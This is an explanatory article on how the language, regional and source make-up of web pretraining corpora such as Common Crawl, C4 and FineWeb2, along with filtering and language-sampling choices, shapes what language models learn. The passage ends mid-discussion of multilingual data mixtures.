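# The languages, regions and sources of pretraining corpora, and their effect on what language models know and value

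## What pretraining text is and which languages it comes in

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time. It learns to do this from a very large body of text, called its corpus, most of which comes from the public web. Languages and countries do not appear on the web in proportion to their populations, so a model trains on far more English than Arabic, and on far more text from European websites than from African ones.

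*Expressed values* are the attitudes and judgments that appear in a model's answers to questions about subjects such as elections, marriage, religion and war. The term does not imply that the model has inner convictions. The central question is how much the make-up of a model's corpus shapes its expressed values. San Martín (2025), in *Toward human-centered AI-assisted terminology work*, lists three sources of bias in language models: the composition of the training text, algorithms that can exaggerate patterns that are already common, and a later stage in which human reviewers steer the model toward answers they approve of. Counting languages and countries addresses only the first of these.

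### How a model learns from a corpus

Models process text as tokens, which *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes as common sequences of characters. A frequent word is usually a single token, while a long, rare word breaks into several. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, is one exercise repeated across the whole corpus. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The training program then looks up the token that actually came next and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that this token would get a slightly higher probability another time. The usual measure of error for one prediction is

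loss = −ln p(actual next token | preceding tokens)

The loss is about 0.7 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. Training lowers the average loss over the corpus. Nobody has to label sentences as true, false, decent or offensive, which is why developers can use so much text. They also need that much because, as Stoltz and colleagues point out, most sequences of even three or four words are rare, so good probabilities take a huge amount of text. Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026).

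The average loss that training reduces is the sum of w × L over all languages, where w is the fraction of training tokens in a language and L is the average loss on that language. If English makes up 42% of the tokens and Arabic 0.7%, an improvement in predicting English counts sixty times as much as an equal improvement in predicting Arabic. The imbalance is smaller in practice because developers can change the shares before training, and because some of what a model learns in one language helps it in another, which is called transfer.

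Pretraining produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. Given "The capital of Japan is", it will very probably continue with "Tokyo". It will also continue "A married woman should", with probabilities that depend on how the writers in its corpus tended to finish such sentences. This is the simplest reason to expect a corpus to shape the values a model expresses. But few people ever talk to a base model. Developers first turn it into an assistant through post-training, which uses example answers, people's ratings of rival answers, and reinforcement learning (training that rewards answers with high scores). When the assistant approves or condemns something, the attitude could come from the corpus, from post-training or from both, and we can't tell which from the answer alone.

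### Language, place of writing, subject and kind of source

Suppose a blogger in Lagos writes a post in English about the temples of Kyoto. The language is English, the place of writing is Nigeria, the subject is Japan and the kind of source is a blog. A count by language groups the post with a Texas court ruling. A count by country domain cannot assign it to a country if the blog has a .com address, and a count by server location classifies it as American if the blog is hosted in Virginia. The post might teach a model a little about Japan and how a Nigerian visitor sees it, but a statistic that records only the language would show neither.

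Researchers know least about where pretraining text was written. San Martín notes that there are no data on this for Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages from which most open corpora derive. The nearest substitute is a 2021 analysis by Dodge and colleagues of C4, a filtered corpus made from that archive. It found 51.3% of the content on servers in the United States and 3.4% on servers in India, the next largest host. But server location is a poor guide to where text was written, because the three most common web domains in Common Crawl are Wikipedia and the blogging platforms Blogspot and WordPress, which anyone in the world can use.

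The mix of languages varies by type of source. *Infini-News* (2026) indexes Common Crawl's separate news archive, which has 1.36 billion articles from August 2016 to April 2026. Between 507 and 521 million of them are in English, depending on the language detector. That is 37 or 38% of the news, somewhat less than English's share of the general crawl. Most of the general crawl is neither news nor encyclopedia articles. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sorts web domains by how many important sites link to them. In August 2026, the two least connected tiers held 70.5% of the pages that had a reasonable amount of text. Sites in these tiers include those of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor.

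The mix of publishers in a corpus can change without its language changing, and a table of languages would not show the difference. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) traces articles from state media outlets in FineWeb, an English corpus made from Common Crawl. These outlets supplied 0.2 to 0.5% of the pages in each crawl it lists from 2013–2015 and 2019–2020. Outlets under government control provided 27 to 45% of those state media pages in the earlier years and 58 to 69% in the later ones, and editorially independent state media provided nearly all the rest.

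Some text has no human author. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated or edited, up from almost nothing before 2022, with a higher share among English pages than among pages in other languages. They correct for detector errors, but their comparison between languages relies on a single detector for all non-English pages, because their other one caught only 15% of the AI text in a multilingual test. It is hard to say where AI text was written, and a new model trained on it learns, in part, the style and habits of older models.

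### What Common Crawl contains

Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl holds 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, according to *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), and about a third of the addresses were new to the archive. Common Crawl runs a language detector that recognises 160 languages and can report up to three per page, but its published table uses only each page's main language. In the November 2025 crawl (2025-47), English was the main language of 42.1% of pages, followed by Russian at 6.5%.

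The share of pages counted as English depends heavily on that choice of a single main language. In the newest crawl, from August 2026, Visokay and colleagues found that 35.9% of pages were in English only, 37.3% had no English, and 25.0% combined English with another language. English therefore appeared on about 61% of pages. The 42% figure falls between 35.9% and 61%, as expected, although the two datasets use different rules for which pages to include.

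For regions, Common Crawl offers only a rough indicator, the ending of the web address. It maps endings such as .ng or .de to continents. In the crawls of early 2026 the shares of pages were:

| Web address ending | Share of pages, 2026 |
|---|---|
| .com and .net (no region) | 44.95% |
| European | 29.70% |
| Asian | 8.89% |
| .org | 5.52% |
| South American | 2.97% |
| North American | 1.59% |
| Oceanian | 1.48% |
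| .edu, .gov and .mil | 1.31% |
| African | 0.61% |
| Other | 2.99% |

The North American figure is too low, since American sites mostly use .com, .org, .edu and .gov. The African figure is also too low, because it leaves out pages like the Lagos blogger's .com page, but nobody knows by how much. Still, Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people, and a great many .com pages would have to be African to bring its share close to that. A .com address doesn't reliably indicate English, since only 67.5% of .com websites use it, according to W3Techs (2026), a firm that surveys web technology.

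These figures describe the archive, which is only a sample of the web. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026) notes that all of Common Crawl's published statistics document each crawl as released and do not model what the crawler samples from. In the domain table, for example, British .uk addresses fell from 1.75% of pages in 2022 to 0.77% in 2023, then rose to 2.09% in 2024. Brazilian and Australian addresses also dipped in 2023. A change in what the crawler collected is a much more likely explanation than all three countries' webs shrinking by about half and then recovering.

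### Why other counts of the web disagree

The most familiar figure for English is higher than Common Crawl's. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) put it at 49.5% in mid-August 2026, with Spanish at 6.0% and Chinese at 1.3%. These are shares of websites, regardless of size. All the blogs on wordpress.com together count as one site, according to W3Techs' *Technologies Overview*.

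The Observatory of Linguistic and Cultural Diversity on the Internet (OBDILCI), a civil-society group, has a more serious objection. It argues that W3Techs gives each website one language, and chooses English whenever the site has an English version. OBDILCI's *W3Techs Multilingualism Bias* works through an imaginary web of five sites:

- one with 10 English pages
- one with 5 English and 5 French pages
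- one with 10 pages each in English, Spanish and French
- one with 2 French pages
- one with 10 Spanish pages

English accounts for 25 of the 62 pages, or 40%. But three of the five sites have some English, so the one-language method gives 60%. The proposed correction divides that figure by the average number of language versions per site. The five sites have eight versions, an average of 1.6, so the corrected figure is 37.5%. This is English's share of language versions, which differs slightly from its share of pages.

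W3Techs' own numbers support the objection. Its published shares for individual languages add up to just under 100%, whereas counting bilingual sites under both of their languages would push the total well above that. The size of the correction is less certain. In April 2026 OBDILCI ran its first direct measurement, on a list of the million most visited sites. *1st MECILDI runs 4/2026* (2026) reports 22% English and about three language versions per site. It presents this as confirmation of the formula because it calculates 56% divided by 3 as roughly 22%, but the correct result is a little under 19%.

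OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026) estimates that 20.1% of the whole web is in English and 19.0% in Chinese. These figures come from a model rather than measurements. According to Pimienta (2024), in *Inventaire et comparaisons de toutes les méthodes de mesure des langues*, the model starts from the number of speakers of each language in each country and the percentage of people there who are online. It assumes that the supply of pages roughly follows the number of connected speakers, then adjusts for indicators such as traffic and the languages that software supports. Pimienta, who writes for the group, puts the uncertainty at about ±20% and says that this is also an estimate. Because the model assumes that content roughly matches speakers, its near-parity between English and Chinese is weak evidence that such parity exists. The web-filtering company Netsweeper provides some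 outside support. In 2023 it reported 26% English and 20% Chinese across 12 billion pages, but it has not published its method and did not answer Pimienta's questions about it.

Wilson and colleagues set Common Crawl's page shares beside each language's share of the world's speakers. With the other counts added, the picture for four languages is this:

| Language | Pages in Common Crawl, late 2025 | Websites, W3Techs, August 2026 | Million most visited sites, OBDILCI, April 2026 | Whole web, OBDILCI estimate, 2026 | World's speakers, Wilson and colleagues |
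|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1% | 49.5% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 18.5% |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 1.3% | 2.8% | 19.0% | 14.3% |
| Russian | 6.5% | 3.4% | 3.9% | 3.8% | 3.1% |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 0.6% | 1.6% | 3.7% | 4.1% |

The English and Russian shares of Common Crawl's pages are each more than twice their shares of the world's speakers. The Chinese share of pages is about two fifths of its share of speakers, and the Arabic share is about a sixth. The one-language-per-site problem cannot explain the 42% for English, because Common Crawl counts pages. Either its crawler collects disproportionately many English pages, or OBDILCI's estimate of English is too low, or both.

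Chinese is the hardest language to measure, with estimates of its share of the web ranging from 1.3% to 19%. OBDILCI warns against extending its 2.8% to the whole web, since the lists of most visited sites draw on Western sources and probably miss sites that people in China use. Pimienta also reports that half of the Chinese websites in one sample carried a tag declaring the page to be English, which would mislead any method that relies on the tag. Much of the Chinese shortfall in Common Crawl may therefore be text that exists but that the crawler does not reach. The figures for Arabic conflict too. Common Crawl, W3Techs and the run on the most visited sites put it between 0.6% and 1.6%, while OBDILCI's whole-web estimate is 3.7% and the Netsweeper count that Pimienta reports is 5%, which is above Arabic's share of the world's speakers. Arabic pages may really be scarce, or the crawl and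 the site lists may miss the same pages, and it is hard to tell which because Netsweeper's method is unpublished. This matters to anyone building a corpus, because a better crawler would help only if the pages exist.

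## How crawling and filtering change which languages and places get in

Each monthly Common Crawl starts from a list of known web domains, called seeds, and follows links outward, so it misses sites that are neither on the list nor linked from the pages it visits. Common Crawl (2024) acknowledged that its data had always leaned towards English, and asked speakers of other languages to send in addresses. Common Crawl's *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025) reports that 67 people made 266 contributions in about a year, which added over 4,700 addresses to the seeds. This is tiny next to the 40.2 million hosts in the August 2026 crawl, but it could matter a lot for a language with only a few dozen websites.

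Arabic got a much larger donation in 2026, when the Qatar Computing Research Institute gave Common Crawl 30,000 domains that ten native speakers had rated for quality. Common Crawl dropped the poor and unreachable ones and found only 46% of the remaining 19,001 in its three latest crawls. Some of the others may have closed, but the result suggests that the crawler misses a good deal of existing Arabic content. The institute took its list from 80 older Common Crawl archives, so the list leaves out any site that the crawler has never found. After a last check for Arabic content, 18,200 domains remained for future crawls, and nobody has yet reported whether they raise the Arabic share.

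Web addresses in the same list are a poor guide to where sites come from. Only about 15% of the domains had a country code, and some of those codes are misleading. Arabic sites use .me for "Middle East", but .me is Montenegro's code, so a count by country code would place them in Europe.

*A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) notes that Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI run their own crawlers. The rest of this section therefore describes open corpora better than it does those behind the best-known commercial models.

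After the crawl, a program strips out each page's code and menus and keeps the running text. How much text this step loses in each language is largely unknown. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) built corpora for more than a thousand languages from Common Crawl with a single extraction program, but its experiments begin after extraction, so they don't measure these losses. File size limits also introduced a small bias. Until March 2025, Common Crawl cut files off at one mebibyte (about a million bytes). A Hindi or Thai character takes three bytes and an English letter takes one, so very long Hindi pages were cut off after fewer characters, though few pages are that long.

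### Language identification

A language identifier is usually a small program that uses short runs of characters to predict a page's language and gives a confidence score between 0 and 1. Developers keep a page if its score is above a threshold. If the identifier has no label for a language, pages in that language are either discarded or end up in another language's corpus. Older identifiers have between 100 and 200 labels, while GlotLID, which Penedo and colleagues chose, has 1,880.

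Even a very accurate language identifier makes many mistakes across billions of pages, so a rare language's corpus can consist mostly of pages in other languages even when the identifier has a label for it. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) found that GlotLID wrongly applied a given label to 0.006% of test items on average. At that rate, a crawl of 2.14 billion pages would put about 128,000 wrong pages under every label. If a language had 5,000 real pages, they would make up less than 4% of its corpus. Real mistakes are spread less evenly and are concentrated where a small language has a large relative. In such cases, Penedo and colleagues found that pages in the larger language sometimes made up more than 90% of the smaller one's data.

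In *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues had 51 volunteers read up to 100 lines from each of 205 corpora in five public collections. Fifteen corpora contained no correct sentences. In mC4, which covers 101 languages, 93% of the lines were acceptable when languages were weighted by size, but only 72% when every language counted equally, because the smaller languages tended to have more bad lines. Most of the bad lines were in the wrong language or were not language at all. The volunteers deliberately included the smallest corpora, so these averages are worse than a random sample would give.

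Identifiers have improved since then, but less than the usual tests suggest, since those tests use clean text, often professional translations. CommonLID tests identifiers on web text instead, using 373,230 lines in 109 languages and language varieties, labelled by more than eighty volunteers. The table gives results for five of the eight identifiers tested, each scored only on the languages it covers. The F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if an identifier finds most of a language's lines and rarely assigns that language to other lines.

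| Identifier | Clean translated text (FLORES+) | Web text (CommonLID) | Languages covered in CommonLID |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLD2 | 87.8 | 79.3 | 68 |
| GlotLID | 96.5 | 68.6 | 96 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 90.4 | 68.0 | 76 |
| CLD3 | 71.5 | 66.2 | 55 |
| AfroLID (African languages) | 67.9 | 43.5 | 23 |

The two tests cover different languages, so part of each drop may come from harder languages rather than messier text. On the other hand, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used existing identifiers to find candidate lines for the volunteers, so text that no identifier recognises never entered the test. Large language models did not solve the problem. On a mix of test sets, OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, scored 66.6 for African languages against GlotLID's 90.6, at a far higher cost per line. Some text may have no right label. Most disagreements between two volunteers over the same line were between two kinds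 of Arabic, such as Modern Standard and Egyptian.

A language identifier's training data also affects which pages survive filtering. For most small languages, the only clean text available is religious, usually a Bible translation, so identifiers recognise scripture better than chat or football news. Partly for this reason, and partly because so little else is online, in 70% of FineWeb2's 1,868 corpora more than half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. The training text for those languages is therefore mostly scripture and encyclopedia articles, and includes very little of what speakers write to one another about politics or family life.

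Penedo and colleagues tried to repair two of these problems. Earlier pipelines used one threshold for every language, for instance 0.7 in mC4, which is harsh on languages that identifiers find hard. FineWeb2 sets the threshold from the confidence scores of all pages with a given label:

threshold = max(0.3, min(0.9, median − standard deviation))

The threshold is the median minus the standard deviation, with a lower limit of 0.3. A median of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.12 give a threshold of 0.85. A median of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.25 give 0.15, which is raised to 0.3. To check the formula, the team trained small models on data filtered at different thresholds. Arabic and Russian did best with thresholds above 0.8. Swahili did best at about 0.3, and even that threshold removed almost 65% of the pages labelled Swahili.

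The other repair targeted pages labelled with the wrong language. For each language, the team listed words that are common in it and rare in others. In roughly a third of 1,900 languages, more than 10% of documents contained none of the listed words. The team removed those documents unless the web address pointed to the language. In a manual check of three languages, the share of correctly labelled documents rose by almost 30% in some cases.

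This step also removes English pages, and it removes more from some regions than others. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites that have an "about" page. They used these pages to infer each site's topic, whether a person or an organisation runs it and, for 6.5 million sites, its country, with about 91% accuracy for country. They then ran another page from each site through ten common filters, four of them English identifiers. One of these identifiers, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to reject a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Topic explains part of the gap, since 29% of the East Asian sites belonged to a cluster about industrial equipment, whose pages score badly everywhere. But with topic, length and type of author held constant, Asia still had the lowest scores of any continent on all four identifiers.

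English pages can get lower English scores because language identifiers make mistakes on the names of people, products and places, and because many of these pages really are in two languages. For example, an Osaka hotel's English page can score lower if it includes the hotel's address and menu in Japanese. A country's wealth was not significantly related to its scores.

Filtering for English can affect the values represented in a corpus, although most people would assume this step has nothing to do with opinions. When Lucy and colleagues kept only the 10% of pages that one language identifier, fastText, rated most English, they kept 32% of pages by self-described Christians and 31% of those by Catholics, about three times the average. No developer filters that strictly on an English score, so the effect in a real corpus will be much smaller.

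### Quality filters and their reference sets

A good deal of a crawl is shop listings, error messages and spam, and developers want to train on something better. Many have used a quality classifier. They give it a reference set of text they consider good, such as Wikipedia or textbooks, and a random sample of the crawl. The classifier learns which words are more frequent in the reference set, and then scores every new page:

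P(high quality) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Each x measures how often a word or short phrase occurs on the page, and each w is its weight, which is positive if the word is typical of the reference set. The constant b sets the starting point. Some developers drop every page that scores below a cut-off. For GPT-3, OpenAI instead selected pages at random, with better odds for those with higher scores. The formula measures how closely a page resembles the reference set, not whether it is true or well written, so whoever picks that set also decides, usually without meaning to, whose subjects and style count as good.

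In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) examined the reference set for GPT-3's quality filter, which combined Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. In an open copy of the Reddit part, 1% of the web domains supplied 75% of the documents, with the most coming from the BBC, the Guardian and the Washington Post. The team rebuilt the filter's classifier and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. School newspapers suit this test because they share a genre but come from different neighbourhoods.

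Articles scored higher on average if their school was large, urban or in an area with expensive houses and many graduates. With the other factors held constant, articles from a wholly rural county scored 6.9 percentage points below those from a wholly urban one. Raising the share of adults with a degree from zero to 100% added 5.9 points, and doubling house prices added one. These effects are modest, and the background factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter had a much larger effect, with opinion pieces about Trump and the presidential election scoring 35 points above pieces about food. Writing in the first or second person lowered scores by 5 points, which could matter here because people usually use "I" and "you" when they write about their own faith, marriage or parents.

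The classifier's scores also matched ordinary ideas of quality poorly. Reliable and unreliable news outlets did not score significantly differently, and Pulitzer-winning plays and poetry scored lower than fan fiction. Gururangan and colleagues did not train a model on the filtered text, so their results show whose pages are removed but not how much this changes a model.

AboutMe extended the test from schools to websites of all kinds, and topic again mattered most. Lucy and colleagues kept the top-scoring tenth of pages under a classifier that used Reddit-linked pages as its standard of quality. This retained 32% of news sites and 43% of pages by game developers, while pages by estate agents and home inspectors were among those removed most often. A region's losses to quality classifiers therefore depend heavily on what its people put online in English. Language identifiers, by contrast,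 removed Asian pages more often even after the correction for topic.

Simple rules, such as a minimum length or a limit on repeated lines, carry assumptions about language, even though they look more neutral than a classifier. One well-known set requires a document to contain at least two words from a short list that includes "the", "of" and "with". A rule that favours lines ending in a full stop would ruin a Thai corpus, because Thai does not normally use full stops. Penedo and colleagues adapted such rules by giving each language its own list of common words and its own limits, and trained 207 small models to compare ways of setting them. Models trained on the resulting corpora beat those trained on earlier multilingual collections in 11 of the 14 languages tested, though corpora that specialists had built for a single language sometimes produced better models.

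FineWeb2 still depends on a reference set, because it takes several of its limits from the statistics of each language's Wikipedia. Penedo and colleagues chose between methods by performance on benchmark tasks, which they acknowledge do not measure bias. Large models can also misjudge quality. Common Crawl reported that on the donated Arabic sites, GPT-4o's ratings matched the human raters' for the best and the worst, but it rejected 28.9% of the sites they called medium quality and only 23.4% of those they called low.

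### Word blocklists

The crudest filter removes any page that contains a word on a list. C4, the English corpus that Google made from the April 2019 crawl, used a list that programmers had compiled to keep rude suggestions out of a search box. This filter cut the corpus from 198 billion to 156 billion tokens. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, grouped 100,000 of the removed pages by topic and found that only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Others were about medicine, law or politics. Pages that mention sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. In a sample of removed pages, 22% of those with the word "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, and several were about same-sex marriage.

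Dialects fared very differently. With a model trained on tweets and census data, Dodge and colleagues estimated which variety of English each page was in:

| Variety of English | Share of pages that the blocklist removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |

The labels describe how a text reads, not who wrote it, and the model that assigned them was built on tweets, so it may misjudge longer pages. But such errors cannot easily explain a gap as wide as 42% to 6%. After filtering, African American English made up 0.07% of the documents in the corpus. mC4 also excluded pages with bad words, so the practice was not confined to English. Filtering left C4 with less discussion of gay life, including calm and factual discussion. This could plausibly affect the values expressed by models trained on it, but Dodge and colleagues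 did not test whether any model's answers changed.

### Removing duplicates

The same text often appears at many addresses, and training on all the copies wastes computing time. FineWeb2 looks for near-copies by comparing sequences of five words. If s is the share of distinct sequences that two pages have in common, its settings catch the pair with a probability of

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

which is about 5% for pages that share half their sequences, 77% at three quarters and 99% at 85%. One page from each group of copies stays. Chinese and Thai do not put spaces between words, so the program needs a tool that splits them, and for languages with no tool of their own Penedo and colleagues borrowed one from a close relative.

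They found that removing duplicates helped some languages much more than others, and that the benefit was unrelated to how much text a language has. They then partly reversed the step by putting pages with a moderate number of copies back in up to ten times, because pages with no copies or a huge number failed the later quality filters most often. This improved the models. It probably also gives extra weight to text that other sites often republish, such as news agency reports. If so, it matters which agencies are included, since governments run some of them, but nobody seems to have measured this by country or publisher.

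### Translated pages and American English

None of these steps reliably removes machine-translated text. When software translates an American hotel site into Swahili, the result contains real Swahili words in roughly the right order, so it can pass the language identifier and the word lists. It then counts as Swahili text, although nobody in East Africa wrote it.

The clearest measured case of machine-generated text in a corpus is in English. Dodge and colleagues found that the largest source in C4 was Google's patent site, which translates foreign patents by machine. More than a tenth of the patents in the corpus came from offices that require another language, such as Japan's. That share is an upper limit on machine translation, because some offices also accept human translations. Some of the translated patents were old paper documents that had first gone through text-recognition software,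 which adds errors. There is no comparable count for small languages, where a few thousand translated pages could outnumber all the others. The problem has very likely grown now that about a quarter of web pages contain text that AI has written or edited.

In the server count for C4, the United States had 51.3% of pages, and other countries with tens of millions of English speakers had far fewer. As Dodge and colleagues word it, the figures for these countries are percentages of the American count, not of the whole corpus: 3.4% for India, 0.1% for the Philippines, 0.06% for Pakistan and 0.03% for Nigeria. India's share of the corpus would then be about 1.7%, and Nigeria's figure amounts to only a few dozen pages in a sample of 175,000. Some of these countries' sites are hosted on American servers, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

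Spelling provides a check that does not depend on servers. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, such as "color" and "colour". They calculated the American form's share of each pair's occurrences and averaged those shares. They also scored wider usage by checking whether phrases of two to five words are more frequent in American or British books. This second method correctly distinguished American from British news passages 93% of the time.

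| Corpus | American share, spelling | American share, vocabulary | American share, wider usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus (novels) | 86.8% | 75.0% | 79.9% |
| RefinedWeb | 77.3% | 68.4% | 74.0% |
| Dolma (sample) | 77.3% | 67.8% | 75.1% |
| RedPajama (sample) | 76.0% | 66.1% | 72.4% |
| C4 | 75.1% | 67.0% | 73.7% |
| Wikipedia | 72.9% | 61.4% | 72.2% |

The spelling figures probably overstate the American share a little, because some British publishers also write "organize". But vocabulary and wider usage also lean American in all six corpora. Without a matching count for the unfiltered crawl, we can't say how much of this comes from the filters and how much from the web itself. Nayeem and Rafiei found a similar American share, 76%, in 21 public datasets for post-training, and the models they asked for English without specifying a variety mostly wrote American English. The remaining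 quarter, counted as British, also includes writing from India, Nigeria, Australia and New Zealand, where schools and newspapers largely follow British conventions.

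## How developers set the share of each language

After filtering, a developer decides how much text in each language to train the model on. Sampling the filtered crawl at random would preserve its imbalance, which is extreme for languages with little text. In *UniMax*, Chung, Constant and colleagues (2023) counted 9.7 trillion characters of English in mC4, over 92,000 times as many as in Yoruba, which has tens of millions of speakers, mostly in Nigeria. Developers of multilingual models therefore tend to use less English than random sampling would give, and to repeat the data for languages with little text several times.

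### Temperature sampling and UniMax

The traditional rule has a single setting, the temperature τ:

share of language i = nᵢ^(1/τ) / (n₁^(1/τ) + n₂^(1/τ) + …)

Here nᵢ is the amount of text in language i. A temperature of 1 keeps the corpus's own proportions, and higher temperatures bring the shares closer to equal. Google's mBERT used 1.43, while Facebook's XLM-R and Google's mT5 used 3.33.

Chung and colleagues proposed UniMax as a replacement for temperature sampling. It limits the number of passes over each language's data and otherwise divides the training budget equally among languages. The table shows both rules applied to three imaginary languages, with a budget of 1,000 billion tokens, a temperature of 3.3 and a UniMax limit of four passes. Amounts are in billions of tokens.

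| Language | Text available | Temperature rule | Passes | UniMax | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 900 | 570 (57%) | 0.6 | 600 (60%) | 0.7 |
| Medium | 90 | 284 (28%) | 3.2 | 360 (36%) | 4 |
| Small | 10 | 146 (15%) | 14.6 | 40 (4%) | 4 |

UniMax starts with the smallest language. An equal split would give each of the three languages 333 billion tokens, but the limit of four passes over the data caps the smallest at 40 billion. Splitting the remaining 960 billion equally would give the other two 480 billion each, but the same limit caps the medium language at 360 billion. The large language gets the remaining 600 billion.

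The temperature rule gives the small language 15% of the training, but most of that is repetition. A model that sees the same text about 15 times may memorise it and become worse at predicting new text in that language, which is called overfitting. UniMax reduces this risk, but it leaves the small language with only 4%. It also ignores how much text the larger languages have. Chung and colleagues consider this an advantage, because those amounts partly reflect how crawlers collect text. mC4 has 70 times as much English as Chinese, and mT5 trained on 3.4 times as much English as Chinese. UniMax would give the two languages equal shares as long as Chinese stayed under the repetition limit, and a developer whose users mostly write English may not want that.

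Real corpora are more uneven than this example. At mT5's temperature and a budget of a trillion tokens, a model goes through the smallest languages in mC4 more than 100 times. Chung and colleagues trained models of three sizes and tested them on held-out Yoruba text. With heavy repetition, the smallest model showed no obvious overfitting, the middle one a little and the largest a lot. Earlier researchers had compared temperatures on smaller models or in shorter runs, so they could easily have missed the problem. UniMax also gave the best average results on TyDi QA, a test for which native speakers wrote the questions in each language.

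The right limit on passes is unsettled. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports that models tolerate much more repetition of scarce text when it is mixed with plentiful other text, and that larger models benefit more from it. A limit of four passes may therefore be too strict, but Chung and colleagues' models also overfitted Yoruba in a mixture, though after far more passes.

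### How much one language helps another

Both rules look only at the amount of text in each language and leave out transfer. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured transfer as part of 774 training runs on Common Crawl text, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. (Some of the runs compared adapting an existing model with training a new one.) They replaced the amount of text in a target language with a larger quantity, its effective data:

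effective data = S(target) + a₁·S(language 1) + a₂·S(language 2) + a₃·S(language 3) + b·S(all others)

Each weight is the value of a token in another language relative to a token in the target language. If Spanish had a weight of 0.2 for Portuguese, five Spanish tokens would help as much as one Portuguese token. The three languages with their own weights are those that most often shared a mixture with the target. S discounts repetition. When a model reads D tokens of a language that has only U different ones, they count as

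S = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ]

where λ sets how fast repeated text loses its value. If λ were 0.1, 15 passes would count as about 8.5, and no number of passes would count as more than 11. On mixtures that Longpre and colleagues had kept out of the fitting, this law explained 82% of the variation in loss, against 70% for the best earlier law. Without separate weights for the three languages, the figure fell to 66%.

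They also estimated how much each of 38 languages helps each of the others. For this they trained models with 2 billion parameters half on one language and half on another. They then recorded how many tokens such a model needed to reach the loss that a model trained only on the target language had after 42 billion. In billions of tokens, the score is

transfer score = (84 − tokens needed) / 42

A two-language model that needs 84 billion tokens has trained on 42 billion in the target language, so the other language has neither helped nor hurt, and the score is 0. A model that needs 63 billion scores +0.5, and one that needs 105 billion scores −0.5. Longpre and colleagues measured only about 80 pairs this way. They predicted the scores of the other pairs from experiments that took less compute, in which they trained a multilingual model further on one language and measured its loss in the others.

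The average score was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that do not. These negative scores mean that a second language usually slowed learning of the first, but less so if the two shared a script. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, ahead of French with 16 and Spanish with 13. Help was often one-sided, and across all pairs the effect of language A on B had no significant correlation with the effect of B on A. Close relatives such as French and Spanish, however, helped each other about equally. Interference was weaker in larger models.

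These scores don't settle how useful English is. Chung and colleagues cite an earlier study of 22 languages in which English was one of only four that worsened overall results in the other languages. That study measured task performance rather than loss, which may explain part of the difference.

### The curse of multilinguality

A model of fixed size has less room for each language as it learns more of them. In 2020 Conneau and colleagues named the resulting loss of quality the curse of multilinguality. To measure it, Longpre and colleagues trained models on mixtures of 4 to 50 languages in equal shares, and fitted this law:

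L = L∞ + A·K^φ / N^α + B·K^ψ / D^β

K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens in the language under test. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and training text. The second and third terms are the errors due to limited model size and limited text. The fit gave φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. Doubling the number of languages while N and D stay the same therefore raises the size term by 8% and lowers the text term by 3%, because transfer replaces some of a language's own text. Longpre and colleagues call this a mild curse.

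Suppose a developer wants to cover four times as many languages without making the model worse at the existing ones. The size term stays the same if N grows by a factor of 4^(φ/α), or about 1.4. The text term stays the same if the tokens for each language are multiplied by 4^(ψ/β), or about 0.685, which is 32% less text per language. The total number of tokens therefore grows by a factor of 4 × 0.685, or 2.74. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so it grows by a factor of 1.4 × 2.74, or about 3.8. Training four separate models of the original size, each for a quarter of the languages, would take four times as much compute as training one. By this law, a shared model saves very little training compute, though running one model is simpler than running four.

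Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict this in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained models with 1.1 and 3 billion parameters and found no significant curse of multilinguality as the number of languages rose from 25 to 400.

Their first experiments varied the amount of English in a mixture of 30 languages. When the total stayed at 100 billion tokens, loss in the other languages was stable until English reached about 40%, and then rose. When English was added to a fixed 90 billion tokens of the other languages, their loss was largely unaffected even at 60% English. The amount of text in the other languages seems to matter more than English's share. Starting with English or with four large languages and adding the rest later made little lasting difference to loss in the smaller languages.

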